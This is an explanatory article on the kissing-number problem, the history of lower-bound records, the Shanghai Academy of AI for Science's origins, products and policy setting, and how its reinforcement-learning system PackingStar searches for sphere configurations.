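# The Shanghai Academy of AI for Science's "AI for Science 2.0" claim about PackingStar

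## Kissing numbers and the records before PackingStar

In February 2026 the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science (SAIS) announced records in the kissing problem, an old question about how many spheres can touch another sphere at once. The records came from PackingStar, a reinforcement-learning system (a program that learns from rewards for the outcomes of its choices) that SAIS developed with Peking University and Fudan University. 王 (2026), in *人工智能助力 中国团队攻克经典数学难题*, a report for the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, wrote that the work had validated a new kind of human–machine research, in which AI helps explore mathematical structures and no longer just assists with calculation. Judging that claim requires knowing what a record in this subject is and how people were already setting them.

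At most six coins can touch another coin of the same size when all the coins lie flat on a table. Two neighbours overlap if the lines from the middle coin's centre to their centres meet at less than 60°, and a full turn of 360° has room for only six angles of 60°.

The kissing number in n dimensions, written K(n), is the largest number of equal, non-overlapping spheres that can all touch one central sphere of the same size. K(2) is 6 and K(3) is 12. The value of K(3) was very hard to prove because twelve spheres leave gaps around the central one. They have so much room that any two of them can swap places by sliding around the central sphere while all twelve stay in contact with it. A proof has to show that no arrangement can combine these gaps into a hole big enough for a thirteenth.

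The question is traditionally traced to May 1694, when Isaac Newton and the astronomer David Gregory were discussing the stars at Cambridge. Gregory thought a thirteenth ball would fit and Newton thought it wouldn't. These details may be apocryphal, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Discover New Way for Spheres to ‘Kiss’*. Newton was right but had no proof. Several incomplete proofs appeared in the nineteenth century. The survey *Kissing numbers* (Boyvalenkov, Dodunekov and Musin, 2015) credits Kurt Schütte and Bartel van der Waerden with the first detailed proof, in 1953 (some accounts give 1952).

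### From spheres to a table of cosines

Mathematicians restate the problem in terms of angles because nobody can picture 25 dimensions. If every sphere has radius 1, the centre of each outer sphere is at distance 2 from the centre of the central sphere, which it touches. Two outer spheres don't overlap if their centres are at least 2 apart. Those two centres and the central one then form a triangle with two sides of length 2 and a third side of length 2 or more, so the angle at the central point is at least 60°. The cosine of 60° is 1/2, and cosines fall as angles widen, so two outer spheres don't overlap exactly when the cosine of this angle is at most 1/2. This holds in any number of dimensions because three points always lie in a common plane.

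A configuration is then a list of unit vectors (arrows of length 1), one pointing to the centre of each outer sphere, with every pairwise cosine at most 1/2. The Gram matrix is a square table of all the cosines, with one row and one column per vector. For the six coins, its first row is 1, 1/2, −1/2, −1, −1/2, 1/2, and the other rows contain the same numbers shifted along. The values off the diagonal, here −1, −1/2 and 1/2, make up the cosine set.

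The Gram matrix determines a configuration up to rotation and reflection, so one can work with this table of cosines instead of the coordinates. However, most tables of cosines correspond to no arrangement of vectors. A Gram matrix of vectors in n dimensions must be positive semidefinite, which means that no combination of the vectors has a negative squared length, and it can have at most n linearly independent rows.

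Any valid configuration gives a lower bound on the kissing number. *Positive definite functions in distance geometry* (2009) gives a four-dimensional example, with spheres centered at every point that has two coordinates equal to ±√2 and the other two equal to 0. All 24 such points are at distance 2 from the origin, and the angle between any two has a cosine of at most 1/2, so K(4) is at least 24. Checking this takes only arithmetic, and the bound holds whether the arrangement came from a theorem, a lucky guess or a computer search.

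An upper bound is a number that mathematicians have proved no arrangement can exceed. They know the kissing number itself only when the upper and lower bounds are equal. In this field, a "record" nearly always means a lower bound.

A configuration is rational if all its pairwise cosines are fractions of whole numbers, which lets a computer check it without rounding. The generalised kissing number K(n, α) is the largest number of unit vectors in n dimensions with every pairwise cosine at most α, so K(n, 1/2) is the ordinary kissing number. A smaller α forces the vectors further apart, so fewer fit. *Finding Kissing Numbers with Game-theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Tao and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced PackingStar, relates α = 1/3 geometrically to spheres that touch two mutually touching spheres at once, and α = 1/4 to spheres that touch three.

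### The six solved dimensions and the Leech lattice

Mathematicians know the exact kissing number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24, where it is 2, 6, 12, 24, 240 and 196,560 respectively. That was still the full list in November 2026, when *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026) appeared. The list includes dimension 24 but not dimension 5 because of how upper bounds work.

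The standard method, linear programming, uses a polynomial f(t) that is zero or negative for every permitted cosine t, that is, from −1 up to 1/2. For a configuration of N vectors, the sum of f over all N² entries of the Gram matrix is at most N·f(1), because the N diagonal entries contribute f(1) each and the rest contribute nothing positive. The polynomial must also have no negative coefficients when written in terms of a standard family, the Gegenbauer polynomials, and its constant coefficient f₀ in that expansion must be above zero. The same sum is then at least N²·f₀, so N can be at most f(1)/f₀.

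In 8 and 24 dimensions, the right polynomial gives upper bounds of exactly 240 and 196,560, which known configurations already reached. Vladimir Levenshtein found this in 1979, as did Andrew Odlyzko and Neil Sloane independently. In three dimensions, the method's best bound in the survey by Boyvalenkov and colleagues is 13.184, which doesn't rule out a thirteenth ball. In four dimensions, the method gives 25.558, which leaves 25 possible, and Oleg Musin had to strengthen the argument to prove in 2003 that the answer is 24. In five dimensions, the kissing number is still known only to be between 40 and 44.

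The 196,560 spheres in dimension 24 come from the Leech lattice, which John Leech constructed in 1967 from an error-correcting code. A lattice is a grid of points in which every point has the same surroundings. The shortest vectors in the Leech lattice point to the centres of the touching spheres. Up to a common scale, they have three shapes: two coordinates of ±4 and the rest 0; eight coordinates of ±2 and the rest 0; or one coordinate of ±3 and twenty-three of ±1, with rules about which positions and signs may occur. The first two shapes account for 98,256 vectors and the third for 98,304.

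The cosines between these vectors are all ±1, ±1/2, ±1/4 or 0. The polynomial that proves optimality in 24 dimensions is zero at each of these values except 1, so pairs of distinct vectors add nothing to the sum and the arrangement meets the bound exactly. Such an exact match is rare. The arrangement is also the only one of its size, up to rotation and reflection.

The best known configurations in dimensions 17 to 23 came from lower-dimensional slices of the 24-dimensional Leech lattice. Above dimension 24, researchers built configurations by extending the lattice.

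### How the records moved

Error-correcting codes were the main tool for a long time. A code is a set of strings of 0s and 1s that differ from one another in many places, so the strings can be turned into vectors at wide angles. In 1971 Leech and Sloane used codes to build a rational configuration of 1,130 spheres in 13 dimensions. Victor Zinoviev and Thomas Ericson reached 1,154 in 1999. Ma and colleagues describe the larger arrangement as the older one with the coordinates of some spheres slightly adjusted. The adjustment produced irrational cosines, so 1,130 remained the record for rational configurations. A table of rational cosines is easier to check and analyse, though irrational cosines don't make a record doubtful, since algebra can deal with square roots exactly.

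Above 24 dimensions, records set in 1982 by lattices built up in layers stood until 2011, when Henry Cohn, Yang Jiao, Abhinav Kumar and Salvatore Torquato found a way to get higher kissing numbers from the Leech lattice. In 25 dimensions, their construction starts with the 196,560 Leech vectors and selects a set S whose pairwise cosines are all at most 1/4. It then replaces each vector x in S with two new ones, made by multiplying x by √(2/3) and adding a 25th coordinate of √(1/3) or −√(1/3).

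Two vectors tilted the same way have cosine at most 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 = 1/2. The two copies of a single x have cosine 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. A tilted vector and an untouched Leech vector have cosine at most about 0.41. No spheres overlap, and each vector in S has been replaced by two, so K(25) is at least 196,560 plus the size of S. With more spare dimensions, one can replace a vector by three and use many separate sets like S together.

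The problem in 25 dimensions thus becomes a search for a large S. The 2011 team had one with 480 vectors. Kallal, Kan and Wang (2016), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Kissing Numbers in Dimensions 25 Through 31*, reached 488 with simulated annealing, a standard search technique. At each step, their program either added a random vector that fitted or removed one with a probability that fell during the run. By comparison, adding vectors in random order until no more fit gives about 238. They then generated 51 separate sets, 24 of them with 488 vectors, and raised the bound in all seven dimensions from 25 through 31. They called their sets "almost certainly suboptimal" and could see no structure in them.

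By 2016, a computer search had already produced the records in dimensions 25 to 31, using a structure that mathematicians had designed. Quanta Magazine reports a similar view from Cohn, a mathematician at the centre of this field, that improvements above dimension 24 often come from computational advances and that several students had made progress there by computer. For the 2026 claim, this means that a further record from a bigger search would have been welcome but wouldn't by itself amount to a new way of doing mathematics.

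In lower dimensions, progress came from ideas. Mikhail Ganzhinov used symmetry groups to improve the records in dimensions 10, 11 and 14 in a 2022 preprint, raising the one in dimension 14 by about 20%, from 1,606 to 1,932. The records in dimensions 17 to 21 had not changed since Leech's slices of 1967. Cohn and Li (2024) improved all five in *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions*. Anqi Li had begun the work in 2022 as an undergraduate class project. Cohn first steered her towards dimensions above 24, but she found that work frustrating and turned to other dimensions.

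In the slices from 19 dimensions to 21, most of the vectors have eight coordinates of ±1 and the rest 0, with an even number of minus signs. Li's small change was to make that number odd, which keeps the same number of spheres but makes room for more. Suppose an extra vector has the same length as the others and n coordinates all of size √(8/n). Under the even rule, some existing vector could agree with it in all eight signs and lie too close. Under the odd rule, the new vector's signs can be chosen so that every existing vector of this kind disagrees with it in at least one place, which leaves just enough space. In 21 dimensions, 2,048 extra spheres fit.

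The proof needs no computer calculation, and in a later version of the paper Cohn and Li state that artificial intelligence played no role in the discoveries. They don't think their configurations are the best possible. In 17 dimensions, for instance, the lower bound is now 5,730 and the upper bound is 10,978. Cohn told Quanta Magazine that the long stagnation "wasn’t because we were converging on the truth."

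A new configuration can also be valuable when it only matches the record. For decades, people knew of two arrangements of 40 spheres in five dimensions, and most expected no others. Then Ferenc Szöllősi published a third, and Cohn and another student found a fourth.

AI first set a record in 2025, when AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, raised the lower bound in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. Ma and colleagues think it probably did so by shifting the coordinates of the known 592 spheres, which were loose enough to move, and say the result has no clear geometric structure. Their explanation of the method is a guess, and they were presenting a rival system, but a gain of one sphere is modest. The records then stood as follows in the dimensions where the bound had risen since the work of 1967 and 1971 or, above 24 dimensions, since 2011.

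| Dimension | Earlier lower bound | Lower bound in mid-2025 | Year of latest record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 510 | 2022 |
| 11 | 592 | 593 | 2025 |
| 13 | 1,130 | 1,154 | 1999 |
| 14 | 1,606 | 1,932 | 2022 |
| 17 | 5,346 | 5,730 | 2024 |
| 18 | 7,398 | 7,654 | 2024 |
| 19 | 10,668 | 11,692 | 2024 |
| 20 | 17,400 | 19,448 | 2024 |
| 21 | 27,720 | 29,768 | 2024 |
| 25 | 197,040 | 197,048 | 2016 |
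| 26 | 198,480 | 198,512 | 2016 |
| 27 | 199,912 | 199,976 | 2016 |
| 28 | 204,188 | 204,368 | 2016 |
| 29 | 207,930 | 208,272 | 2016 |
| 30 | 219,008 | 219,984 | 2016 |
| 31 | 230,872 | 232,874 | 2016 |

The generalised kissing numbers also had records, some from the 1990s and some as recent as 2024. With α = 1/3, the largest known configurations had 240 vectors in 14 dimensions and 546 in 17. With α = 1/4, they had 79 in 12 dimensions, 378 in 20 and 554 in 21.

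王 counts only seven substantive advances on the kissing problem in the fifty years before PackingStar. That seems about right for dimensions up to 31, if one counts rounds of work rather than individual dimensions: 1982, 1999, 2011, 2016, 2022, 2024 and 2025. But four of the seven fall in the last ten of those years, so progress was already speeding up before PackingStar. Only one of those four came from an AI system, AlphaEvolve, which added a single sphere.

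## The Shanghai institute and China's AI-for-science programme, 2023 to 2026

SAIS was less than three years old when it announced PackingStar's records, and it had mostly built AI models for weather, materials and drugs. The city government it worked under wanted useful products, and national policy called for a new "paradigm" of research, a word officials were using before SAIS existed. In 2026, SAIS was therefore claiming to have delivered something the state had already asked for.

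### Founding, leaders and money

In June 2023 Fudan University in Shanghai launched CFFF (Computing for the Future at Fudan), a cloud computing platform for research. Qi Yuan, the professor who had led its construction, and colleagues then proposed to the city's leaders that China develop large AI models for science. The proposal won approval within a week and SAIS officially opened that September, according to Jiang, a People's Daily reporter. The city government and Fudan founded SAIS, according to the Shanghai government's *SAIS builds AI-for-science ecosystem in Shanghai* (2026). "AI for science" covers both the use of AI in research and the AI research aimed at that use. The Chinese term, 科学智能, is also translated as "scientific intelligence".

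Qi has been president of SAIS since 2023 and has also headed Fudan University's own AI institute since 2021. Much of Qi's earlier career was in industry. The biography on Fudan's website lists a doctorate in machine learning from MIT, a tenured post at Purdue University, and jobs as a vice-president at the shopping company Taobao and as vice-president and chief AI scientist at the payments company Ant Group. It also ranks CFFF first in computing power among Chinese universities, without giving a figure.

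Cheng Yuan is vice-dean of SAIS and vice-director of that same Fudan institute, according to China Daily's *Shanghai university launches AI platform for global scientific collaboration* (2025). Wu Libo, who chairs SAIS, is an assistant to Fudan's president. SAIS and Fudan are therefore hardly independent of each other when both are listed as developers of a system. Of the three institutions behind PackingStar, only Peking University is outside this shared leadership.

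The Shanghai government says that SAIS staff are 33 years old on average, that 31 percent came from overseas universities and leading AI laboratories, and that 40 percent have substantial engineering experience from big technology companies. It does not give a headcount. SAIS works with 43 research teams at Fudan and supports 18 interdisciplinary centres there.

Little about SAIS's funding is public. The city's report on science and technology in 2025, *上海科技进步报告*, lists it among Shanghai's "new-type" research institutions, which have more freedom over spending than older state institutes. The city had registered 36 of them. It promises them three to five years of stable support, bars certain uses of the money, and checks their progress against milestones for research, putting results into use and supporting industry. These rules apply to the whole category, and the report gives no budget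 for SAIS. If the institute's support began when it opened, the first funding period would end between late 2026 and 2028, so a striking result in early 2026 would have been well timed.

Qi told Jiang that the goal is "a world-class scientific intelligence institution by 2030". According to a Fudan University page for partners, SAIS aims to advance basic science by developing new AI methods, and to commercialise those methods with help from AI companies and venture capital. The page says the institute brings AI researchers together with scientists from fields such as materials, life sciences, earth sciences, communications, economics and energy, but it doesn't mention mathematics.

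### What SAIS builds

SAIS named several of its models after figures from Chinese mythology. The main ones are:

- Fuxi, which forecasts the weather.
- Suiren, a materials model. Its team assembled a library of 12,000 candidate molecules to speed up the search for new lithium-battery electrolytes.
- NvwaCE, a life-science model for drug design. Jiang describes an Nvwa model for RNA, which the institute combines with its own database of siRNA, short strands of RNA that can silence a gene.
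- PI@Climate, a language model for climate science with training data from more than ten disciplines. It supports climate research, international negotiations and policy-making.

Fuxi has the best evidence behind it. According to the city's report, it ranked first overall in the China Meteorological Administration's demonstration programme for AI forecasting models, a comparison not run by SAIS. It also has users in industry. Fudan University's *New alliance built to boost application of Fuxi meteorology foundation models* (2024) reports that Fudan scientists presented version 2.0 in June 2024 at the launch of a 13-member alliance that included the National Climate Centre and a technology company of the COSCO shipping group. A related system, Mazu, gives cities early warning of several kinds of disaster and is used in 35 countries and regions, by the city's count.

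Jiang gives less detail about Suiren and Nvwa. Jiang writes that Suiren is speeding up the discovery of electrolytes and that Nvwa has overcome bottlenecks in siRNA drug development, but names no electrolyte or drug that either has produced. That isn't surprising for a young institute, since electrolytes and drugs both take years to test.

SAIS had some interest in mathematics before PackingStar. In May 2025 it published a white paper on AI in research with Fudan and Nature Research Intelligence, part of the publisher Springer Nature. Jiemian's *New white paper maps 7 research fields, 28 directions in scientific AI* reports that the paper examined nearly 90 key scientific questions. The white paper, by Xu, Cheng and colleagues, has a chapter on mathematics, with sections on basic theory, optimisation, statistics, scientific computing and complex systems. All eight contributors to that chapter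 listed Fudan as their affiliation and none listed SAIS, though SAIS staff helped write the introduction and the chapter on physical sciences.

The SAIS entry in the city's report on 2025 covers weather, life sciences and materials, and mentions Fuxi, Nvwa, Suiren and Mazu. It doesn't mention PackingStar, although the paper introducing it had appeared in November 2025. Whoever wrote the entry either didn't know of the result or didn't consider it one of the institute's main achievements that year.

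### NovaInspire and Dasheng

SAIS offers AI to scientists in other fields through the NovaInspire (星河启智) platform. Fudan, SAIS and the company INF developed it and launched it on July 26, 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. It is meant to support a project from the first hypothesis to the experiment that tests it. Pandaily's *NovaInspire AI Platform to Debut at WAIC 2025* lists its features as automated reasoning, open-source models, computing power, scientific datasets, links between simulated and physical experiments, and a community of researchers.

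Cheng explained to China Daily how the community part was supposed to work. A scientist proposes a question, and a large model divides it into subtasks and identifies the expertise each one needs. The platform then posts the subtasks for people to carry out. Researchers on the platform are labelled by speciality, so the system can recommend subtasks to suitable people and suggest that people team up.

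The platform has grown since. At launch, Qi said it had more than 200 models, according to City News Service's *Universities call for global cooperation on AI research* (2025). In March 2026 the Shanghai government reported more than 400 "scientific models and tools", along with 22 petabytes (22 million gigabytes) of data and 500 million papers and patent records. The later figure includes tools, so the number of models may not have doubled. These counts also measure only what the platform offers, and neither the Shanghai government nor Jiang reports how many scientists use NovaInspire or names a discovery made with it.

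On March 1, 2026, SAIS and Fudan added an AI agent called Dasheng, a name for the Monkey King of Chinese legend. A user describes a research project in ordinary language, and Dasheng divides it into tasks, chooses tools and works through the tasks on its own, running several copies of itself in parallel for long jobs. *Meet 'Dasheng'* (Wu Wanzhen, 2026) lists its components as foundation models that handle several kinds of data, a long-term shared memory, a set of expert "skills", connections to self-driving laboratories and a security framework. It supports fields including life sciences, earth sciences and the humanities.

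Dasheng therefore does work that Cheng's 2025 scheme left to people. It is also the product SAIS most directly calls a research partner. The accounts of its launch describe its abilities in general terms and give no test results, so they don't show how well it works.

The third developer of NovaInspire, INF, is an AI startup that Pandaily calls Infinite Lightyear. Its main business is in industries such as finance, rather than in science. INF offers language models for finance in the directory of HKSTP, the company that runs Hong Kong's science parks, and says one of them beat GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3 on questions from an exam for financial analysts. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, lists INF as a provider of "trustworthy" generative AI for industries such as finance and education.

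Neither profile names INF's founder or owners, so it is unclear from them whether anyone who runs SAIS has a stake in the company. This matters because SAIS also helps INF, its supplier, develop products, according to the Shanghai government. The same passage credits the institute with incubating two startups, Gewu Zhiyan and Fuxi Zhisuan. A public institute that helps a private partner build products should disclose who owns the partner.

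### The national policy

China's national push for AI in science began before SAIS opened. In March 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology and the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the main funder of basic research, launched a special initiative called "AI for Science" in English. *Special Project of AI for Science Unveiled* (Li, 2023) reports that it would focus on key problems in basic disciplines "such as mathematics, physics, chemistry and astronomy", and on the needs of drug discovery, gene research, breeding and new materials. Xinhua's *China launches project to promote use of AI in sci-tech research* (2023) adds that the ministries wanted stronger overall guidance and more sharing of resources.

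The state news agency also interviewed three experts from Beijing institutions about the initiative: E Weinan of Peking University, Xu Bo of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Zhang Linfeng of the AI for Science Institute. Xu told Xinhua (2023) that AI had become a new paradigm of scientific research, after experiment, theory and computation. He thought China had the data, computing power and uses for it, but could still improve its planning, its design of large systems and cooperation between disciplines. The field already had leading figures and an established vocabulary when SAIS entered it.

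A few days after the launch, the NSFC invited grant applications for research on AI methods that are explainable and work across many tasks. The NSFC's *Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2023) includes applications in mathematics among the priorities, alongside medicine, biology, physics and materials.

The next large step came on August 26, 2025, when the State Council, China's cabinet, released its "AI+" opinions, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The opinions instruct every ministry and provincial government to spread AI through the economy and society. Science and technology is the first of the six areas they cover. The passage on research begins with a call for "new AI-driven scientific research paradigms" to speed up discoveries "from zero to one", a Chinese expression for original breakthroughs. This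 is to be done through large scientific models, AI upgrades to research facilities, and open, shared, high-quality datasets. A second paragraph covers the step "from 1 to N", which means turning breakthroughs into products.

The State Council set numerical targets for the spread of smart devices and AI agents, which is to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but it set none for science. Officials therefore have no agreed measure for judging an institute's claim that a new research paradigm has arrived. The science section mentions cooperation between people and machines only under philosophy and the social sciences, where researchers should move towards "human-computer coordination". For the natural sciences, the State Council wrote about models, facilities and data.

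In March 2026, a few weeks after the PackingStar announcement, China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, its general blueprint for 2026 to 2030. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields. Two consecutive parts of the plan's official text cover things AI for science needs. The first is on self-reliance in science and technology and opens with a chapter on original innovation and key technologies. The second is on "Digital China" and begins with the supply of computing power, algorithms and data.

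### Shanghai's own measures

The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission set out its view of AI for science in May 2024, in a reply to a proposal from the Shanghai branch of the Jiusan Society, one of China's minor political parties. *对市政协十四届二次会议第0104号提案的答复* (2024) calls AI for science the "fifth paradigm" of research, following data-intensive science, which is usually counted as the fourth. The commission planned to support three kinds of scientific model: assistants built on language models, models that speed up calculations, and models that make predictions from several kinds of data. It would start with uses in biomedicine, new materials, new energy and industrial design.

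In the longer term, the commission wanted to explore AI systems "able to propose frontier scientific questions", which would be more than specialists' tools. The city stated this aim more than a year before NovaInspire. The commission gave SAIS the more modest job of gathering good data from the life, earth and material sciences into a collection for training scientific AI. The commission admitted that this was a weak point, because Shanghai's universities and research centres produced plenty of data but lacked a common system for sharing it.

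Two days after NovaInspire's launch in July 2025, another city department, the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization, offered project funding in *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2025年度科学智能“百团百项”专项申报工作的通知* (2025). The scheme's name, “百团百项”, means "a hundred teams, a hundred projects". Each team had to include AI scientists, scientists from the project's field and engineers, and its leader normally had to be 40 or younger. The priority fields were life sciences, material sciences, atmospheric and ocean sciences, spatial information and engineering.

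Mathematics was again missing. The commission summed up its approach as industry setting the problem, scientists answering it and AI solving it. The suggested outline for applications includes market prospects, high returns and the incubation of companies. A project like PackingStar would have struggled to fit it, because nobody has a commercial plan for the kissing number in 25 dimensions. Successful teams must also share data, models and tools on the city's open platform for AI for science. The call doesn't name the platform, but the city's report describes NovaInspire in nearly the same words. If they are the same, grant recipients will be adding their work to a platform that SAIS co-develops.

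Shanghai funds mathematics mainly outside the Academy of AI for Science. Its Institute for Mathematics and Interdisciplinary Sciences has more than 110 researchers in ten teams, including Fields medallists, and receives long-term support under a separate scheme for high-risk basic research. PackingStar came from the Academy rather than the mathematics institute.

### The other institutes

SAIS competes for attention with larger organisations, including one in its own city, Shanghai AI Laboratory. This separate state-backed institute develops both general and scientific AI models. On February 4, 2026 it released Intern-S1-Pro, a scientific model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), of which about 22 billion are active at a time. The model is open-source, and the announcement called it the largest of its kind in the world. The announcement's headline began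 *Towards AI4S 2.0* (AI4S means AI for science), using the same "2.0" label that SAIS used that month.

The laboratory also has a stronger position as an organiser. In September 2025 it set up a national-style alliance for AI in science with more than ten research institutes, according to GMT8 Press' *The establishment of the Shanghai Science and Technology Intelligence Alliance* (2025). Its grant scheme, which began in January 2025, has drawn more than 500 applications from around the world. Li and Xu (2026) report that the chosen projects cover more than ten fields, including mathematics. In March 2026 the laboratory made the scheme part of a larger plan named after Mount Everest, with support at laboratory, city and national level.

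The Chinese Academy of Sciences has the most data of the group. It launched ScienceOne, a foundation model for science, in July 2025. *AI+科学技术让发现提速、转化提效、方法可证* (2025), an article in the journal 科技导报, credits it with 90 petabytes of scientific data, 170 million papers and more than 300 computing tools. For version 2.0, released a year later, the academy's team prepared 8 million examples of scientific reasoning across more than 200 tasks, according to Xinhua's *China Launches Upgraded ScienceOne Omni Scientific Foundation Model* (2026). The academy can also make more training data by running simulations on its own supercomputers. It lists mechanics, astronomy and chemistry among the fields that use the model.

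Beijing's strengths are its people and policy. Peking University says two of its academicians, E Weinan and Tang Chao, were the first to explicitly propose the concept of "AI for Science", in 2018. The university began enrolling graduate students in the subject at its Shenzhen campus in 2023 and founded a School of Scientific Intelligence in 2025. In summer 2025, the city government issued a three-year action plan, which Science and Technology Daily's *Beijing Releases Policy for AI-powered Research* (2025) calls China's first local policy devoted to the field.

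That plan is more concrete than the national one. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's consultation draft, *北京市加快人工智能赋能的科学研究高质量发展行动计划（2025-2027年）*, sets targets for 2027 that include at least eight model applications and shared infrastructure serving at least 100 organisations. Under the draft, research should move from the "workshop" to the "platform", and SAIS describes NovaInspire in similar terms.

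| Institution | Backers | Reported scale | Main type of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIS | Shanghai government, Fudan University | NovaInspire: 400+ models and tools, 22 petabytes of data, 500 million papers and patents (March 2026) | Applied models, above all for weather |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed | Intern-S1-Pro: 1 trillion parameters (February 2026) | Large open models, grants for outside projects |
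| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Central government | ScienceOne: 300+ tools, 90 petabytes of data, 170 million papers (2025) | A shared foundation model and agents |
| Beijing institutions | City government, Peking University | Draft target of at least 100 organisations served by 2027 | Training, shared infrastructure, model applications |

The institutions report their own figures and count different things, so the table gives only a rough sense of scale. It suggests that SAIS couldn't easily stand out by size. Its platform held about a quarter as much data as the academy's had the year before, and several organisations were promising scientists much the same service.

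The same language was also common at the World AI Conference in July 2026. The academy launched ScienceOne 2.0 there on a Friday, and a forum on AI for science the next day had the theme "AI-native closed-loop discovery". Peng Huisheng, a Fudan professor, said that scientific intelligence "cannot remain merely a tool" and called for systems in which people and machines collaborate. Wang Jian, the director of Zhejiang Lab, predicted that AI would become as fundamental as mathematics, but said technology should augment people's abilities, not simply replace them. The Nobel laureate Arieh Warshel warned that designing enzymes with AI still takes deep knowledge of physics and chemistry.

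China Daily's *WAIC holds AI for science forum* (2026) mentions no mathematical result. The new project on show was a plan for weather satellites that builds on Fuxi, and two journals appeared for the first time. Five months after the PackingStar announcement, weather was still the institute's most prominent work at Shanghai's main AI event.

### The value of a mathematical record

The kissing problem appeals to an institute like this mainly because a new record can be checked with arithmetic alone. A new electrolyte has to work in a real battery, and a drug has to pass clinical trials. An institute that officials judge by milestones can report a larger configuration immediately, without waiting for a manufacturer, hospital or regulator.

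PackingStar also fills a gap in SAIS's portfolio. Weather forecasts, battery materials and drug design mostly belong to the "1 to N" side of national policy, which is about putting known science to use. The State Council also wanted breakthroughs "from zero to one", and in 2023 the ministries had put mathematics first in their list of basic disciplines. A record in a problem that goes back to Newton looks like basic science to people who would never read the paper. Whether it counts as "zero to one" is less clear, since most such records improve on an earlier result.

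A program that searches for kissing configurations can score every attempt exactly with very little computation. This makes the problem attractive, but the institute's Suiren and Nvwa work in fields where the final score comes from slow and expensive experiments. A record for kissing configurations is therefore weak evidence that AI will find better batteries or drugs.

It is even weaker evidence for Dasheng, which SAIS launched within weeks of the PackingStar announcement and also presented as a scientist's partner. Dasheng takes instructions in ordinary language and is meant for many fields, while PackingStar is a reinforcement-learning program built for one family of geometric problems. The PackingStar paper also came out more than three months before Dasheng's launch.

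## November 2025: how PackingStar searches

PackingStar builds a kissing configuration as a Gram matrix, adding one row for each new sphere, so a bigger matrix means a better lower bound. One part of the program, the Filler, adds rows until no more fit. Another part, the Corrector, then deletes rows that seem to block further additions, and the Filler runs again.

Ma and colleagues described the rules of this two-player game in November 2025 but left most of the training details for a later version of the preprint. In June 2026 they added those details in a long supplement and changed one of the Corrector's rules.

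### The list of permitted cosines

The game needs a small cosine set, fixed in advance. Without one, an entry could be any number from −1 to 1/2, and the Filler would have infinitely many possible moves. The researchers get this set from a preliminary simulation in ordinary coordinates.

In n dimensions, the simulation takes n − 1 of the spheres already in place and looks for a new sphere that touches all of them, which means its vector has cosine 1/2 with each of theirs. These n − 1 equations restrict the new vector to a line, and it must also have length 1, which leaves at most two positions, mirror images of each other. The simulation repeats this for every group of n − 1 spheres and collects the positions it finds. The number of groups grows quickly. With 50 spheres in 13 dimensions, there are about 121 billion groups of twelve.

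Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from Go programs, then picks which of these positions to fill. It scores each choice by how many spheres it has led to on average over many runs, with a bonus for choices it has rarely tried. Each run continues until no further sphere fits. The researchers count the cosines between all pairs of spheres and stop when the counts settle on a few distinct values. In 13 dimensions they found two usable lists of cosines. One was −1, −1/2, −1/4, 0, 1/4 and 1/2, and the other also included −3/4.

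In the plane, n − 1 is 1, so each new vector only has to make a 60° angle with one existing vector. Starting from a single vector, the simulation adds vectors around the circle in steps of 60° and finds the cosines −1, −1/2 and 1/2.

This procedure favours tight arrangements because every new sphere touches n − 1 others. If the spheres in a good configuration have room to move, they may have far fewer contacts, and the simulation could miss that configuration's cosines.

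### The rules for adding a vector

Adding a vector to a configuration of m vectors means adding a row and a matching column of m cosines, with a 1 in the corner. While m is less than n, the Filler may choose any row of permitted cosines that meets two conditions. The larger matrix must be positive semidefinite, which guarantees that vectors with these cosines exist. It must also have rank m + 1, so the new vector isn't a linear combination of the earlier ones.

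After n vectors the space has no independent directions left. These first n vectors form what the preprint calls the core, and the cosines of any further vector with the core determine that vector completely. The Filler now chooses only n numbers from the list, and the program applies two tests to them:

- The new vector must have length 1. If C is the Gram matrix of the core and g is the column of n chosen cosines, this means gᵀC⁻¹g = 1.
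- The cosines with all the other vectors must be allowed too. The program computes them by multiplying each vector's own core cosines by C⁻¹g. Each result must appear on a second list, which may be the same as the first. In a looser setting, it only has to be at most 1/2.

Most possible columns g fail. There are about 13 billion of them with six permitted values in 13 dimensions, and about 281 trillion with the four values −1, −1/4, 0 and 1/4 in 24 dimensions. The search behind the new records above 24 dimensions used those four values, but the researchers also required every vector to come from the Leech lattice, which cut the candidates to at most 196,560.

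### An example in the plane

Suppose the first two vectors have cosine 1/2, so they are 60° apart, and the permitted cosines are −1, −1/2 and 1/2. A third vector has some cosine a with the first and b with the second. For this core, gᵀC⁻¹g works out as 4/3 × (a² − ab + b²), so the length test becomes

a² − ab + b² = 3/4.

There are nine possible rows (a, b), with these values of a² − ab + b²:

| | b = −1 | b = −1/2 | b = 1/2 |
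|---|---|---|---|
| a = −1 | 1 | **3/4** | 7/4 |
| a = −1/2 | **3/4** | 1/4 | **3/4** |
| a = 1/2 | 7/4 | **3/4** | 1/4 |

Exactly four rows pass. If the first two vectors point to 0° and 60°, the row (−1/2, 1/2) gives the vector at 120°, (−1, −1/2) the one at 180°, (−1/2, −1) the one at 240° and (1/2, −1/2) the one at 300°. With the first two, that makes six vectors, which is the kissing number of the plane.

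The other five rows fail for one of two reasons. If the value is above 3/4, the row breaks the positivity condition, and no vector in any number of dimensions has those cosines. If the value is below 3/4, the vector exists but lies outside the plane. For instance, the row (1/2, 1/2) describes a ball resting on top of two touching balls, at 60° to both, which requires a third dimension.

The second test also works. The cosine between the vectors with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is 4/3 × (ac + bd) − 2/3 × (ad + bc), so the program can compute it without the angles. For the vectors at 120° and 180°, this gives 1/2, which is on the list.

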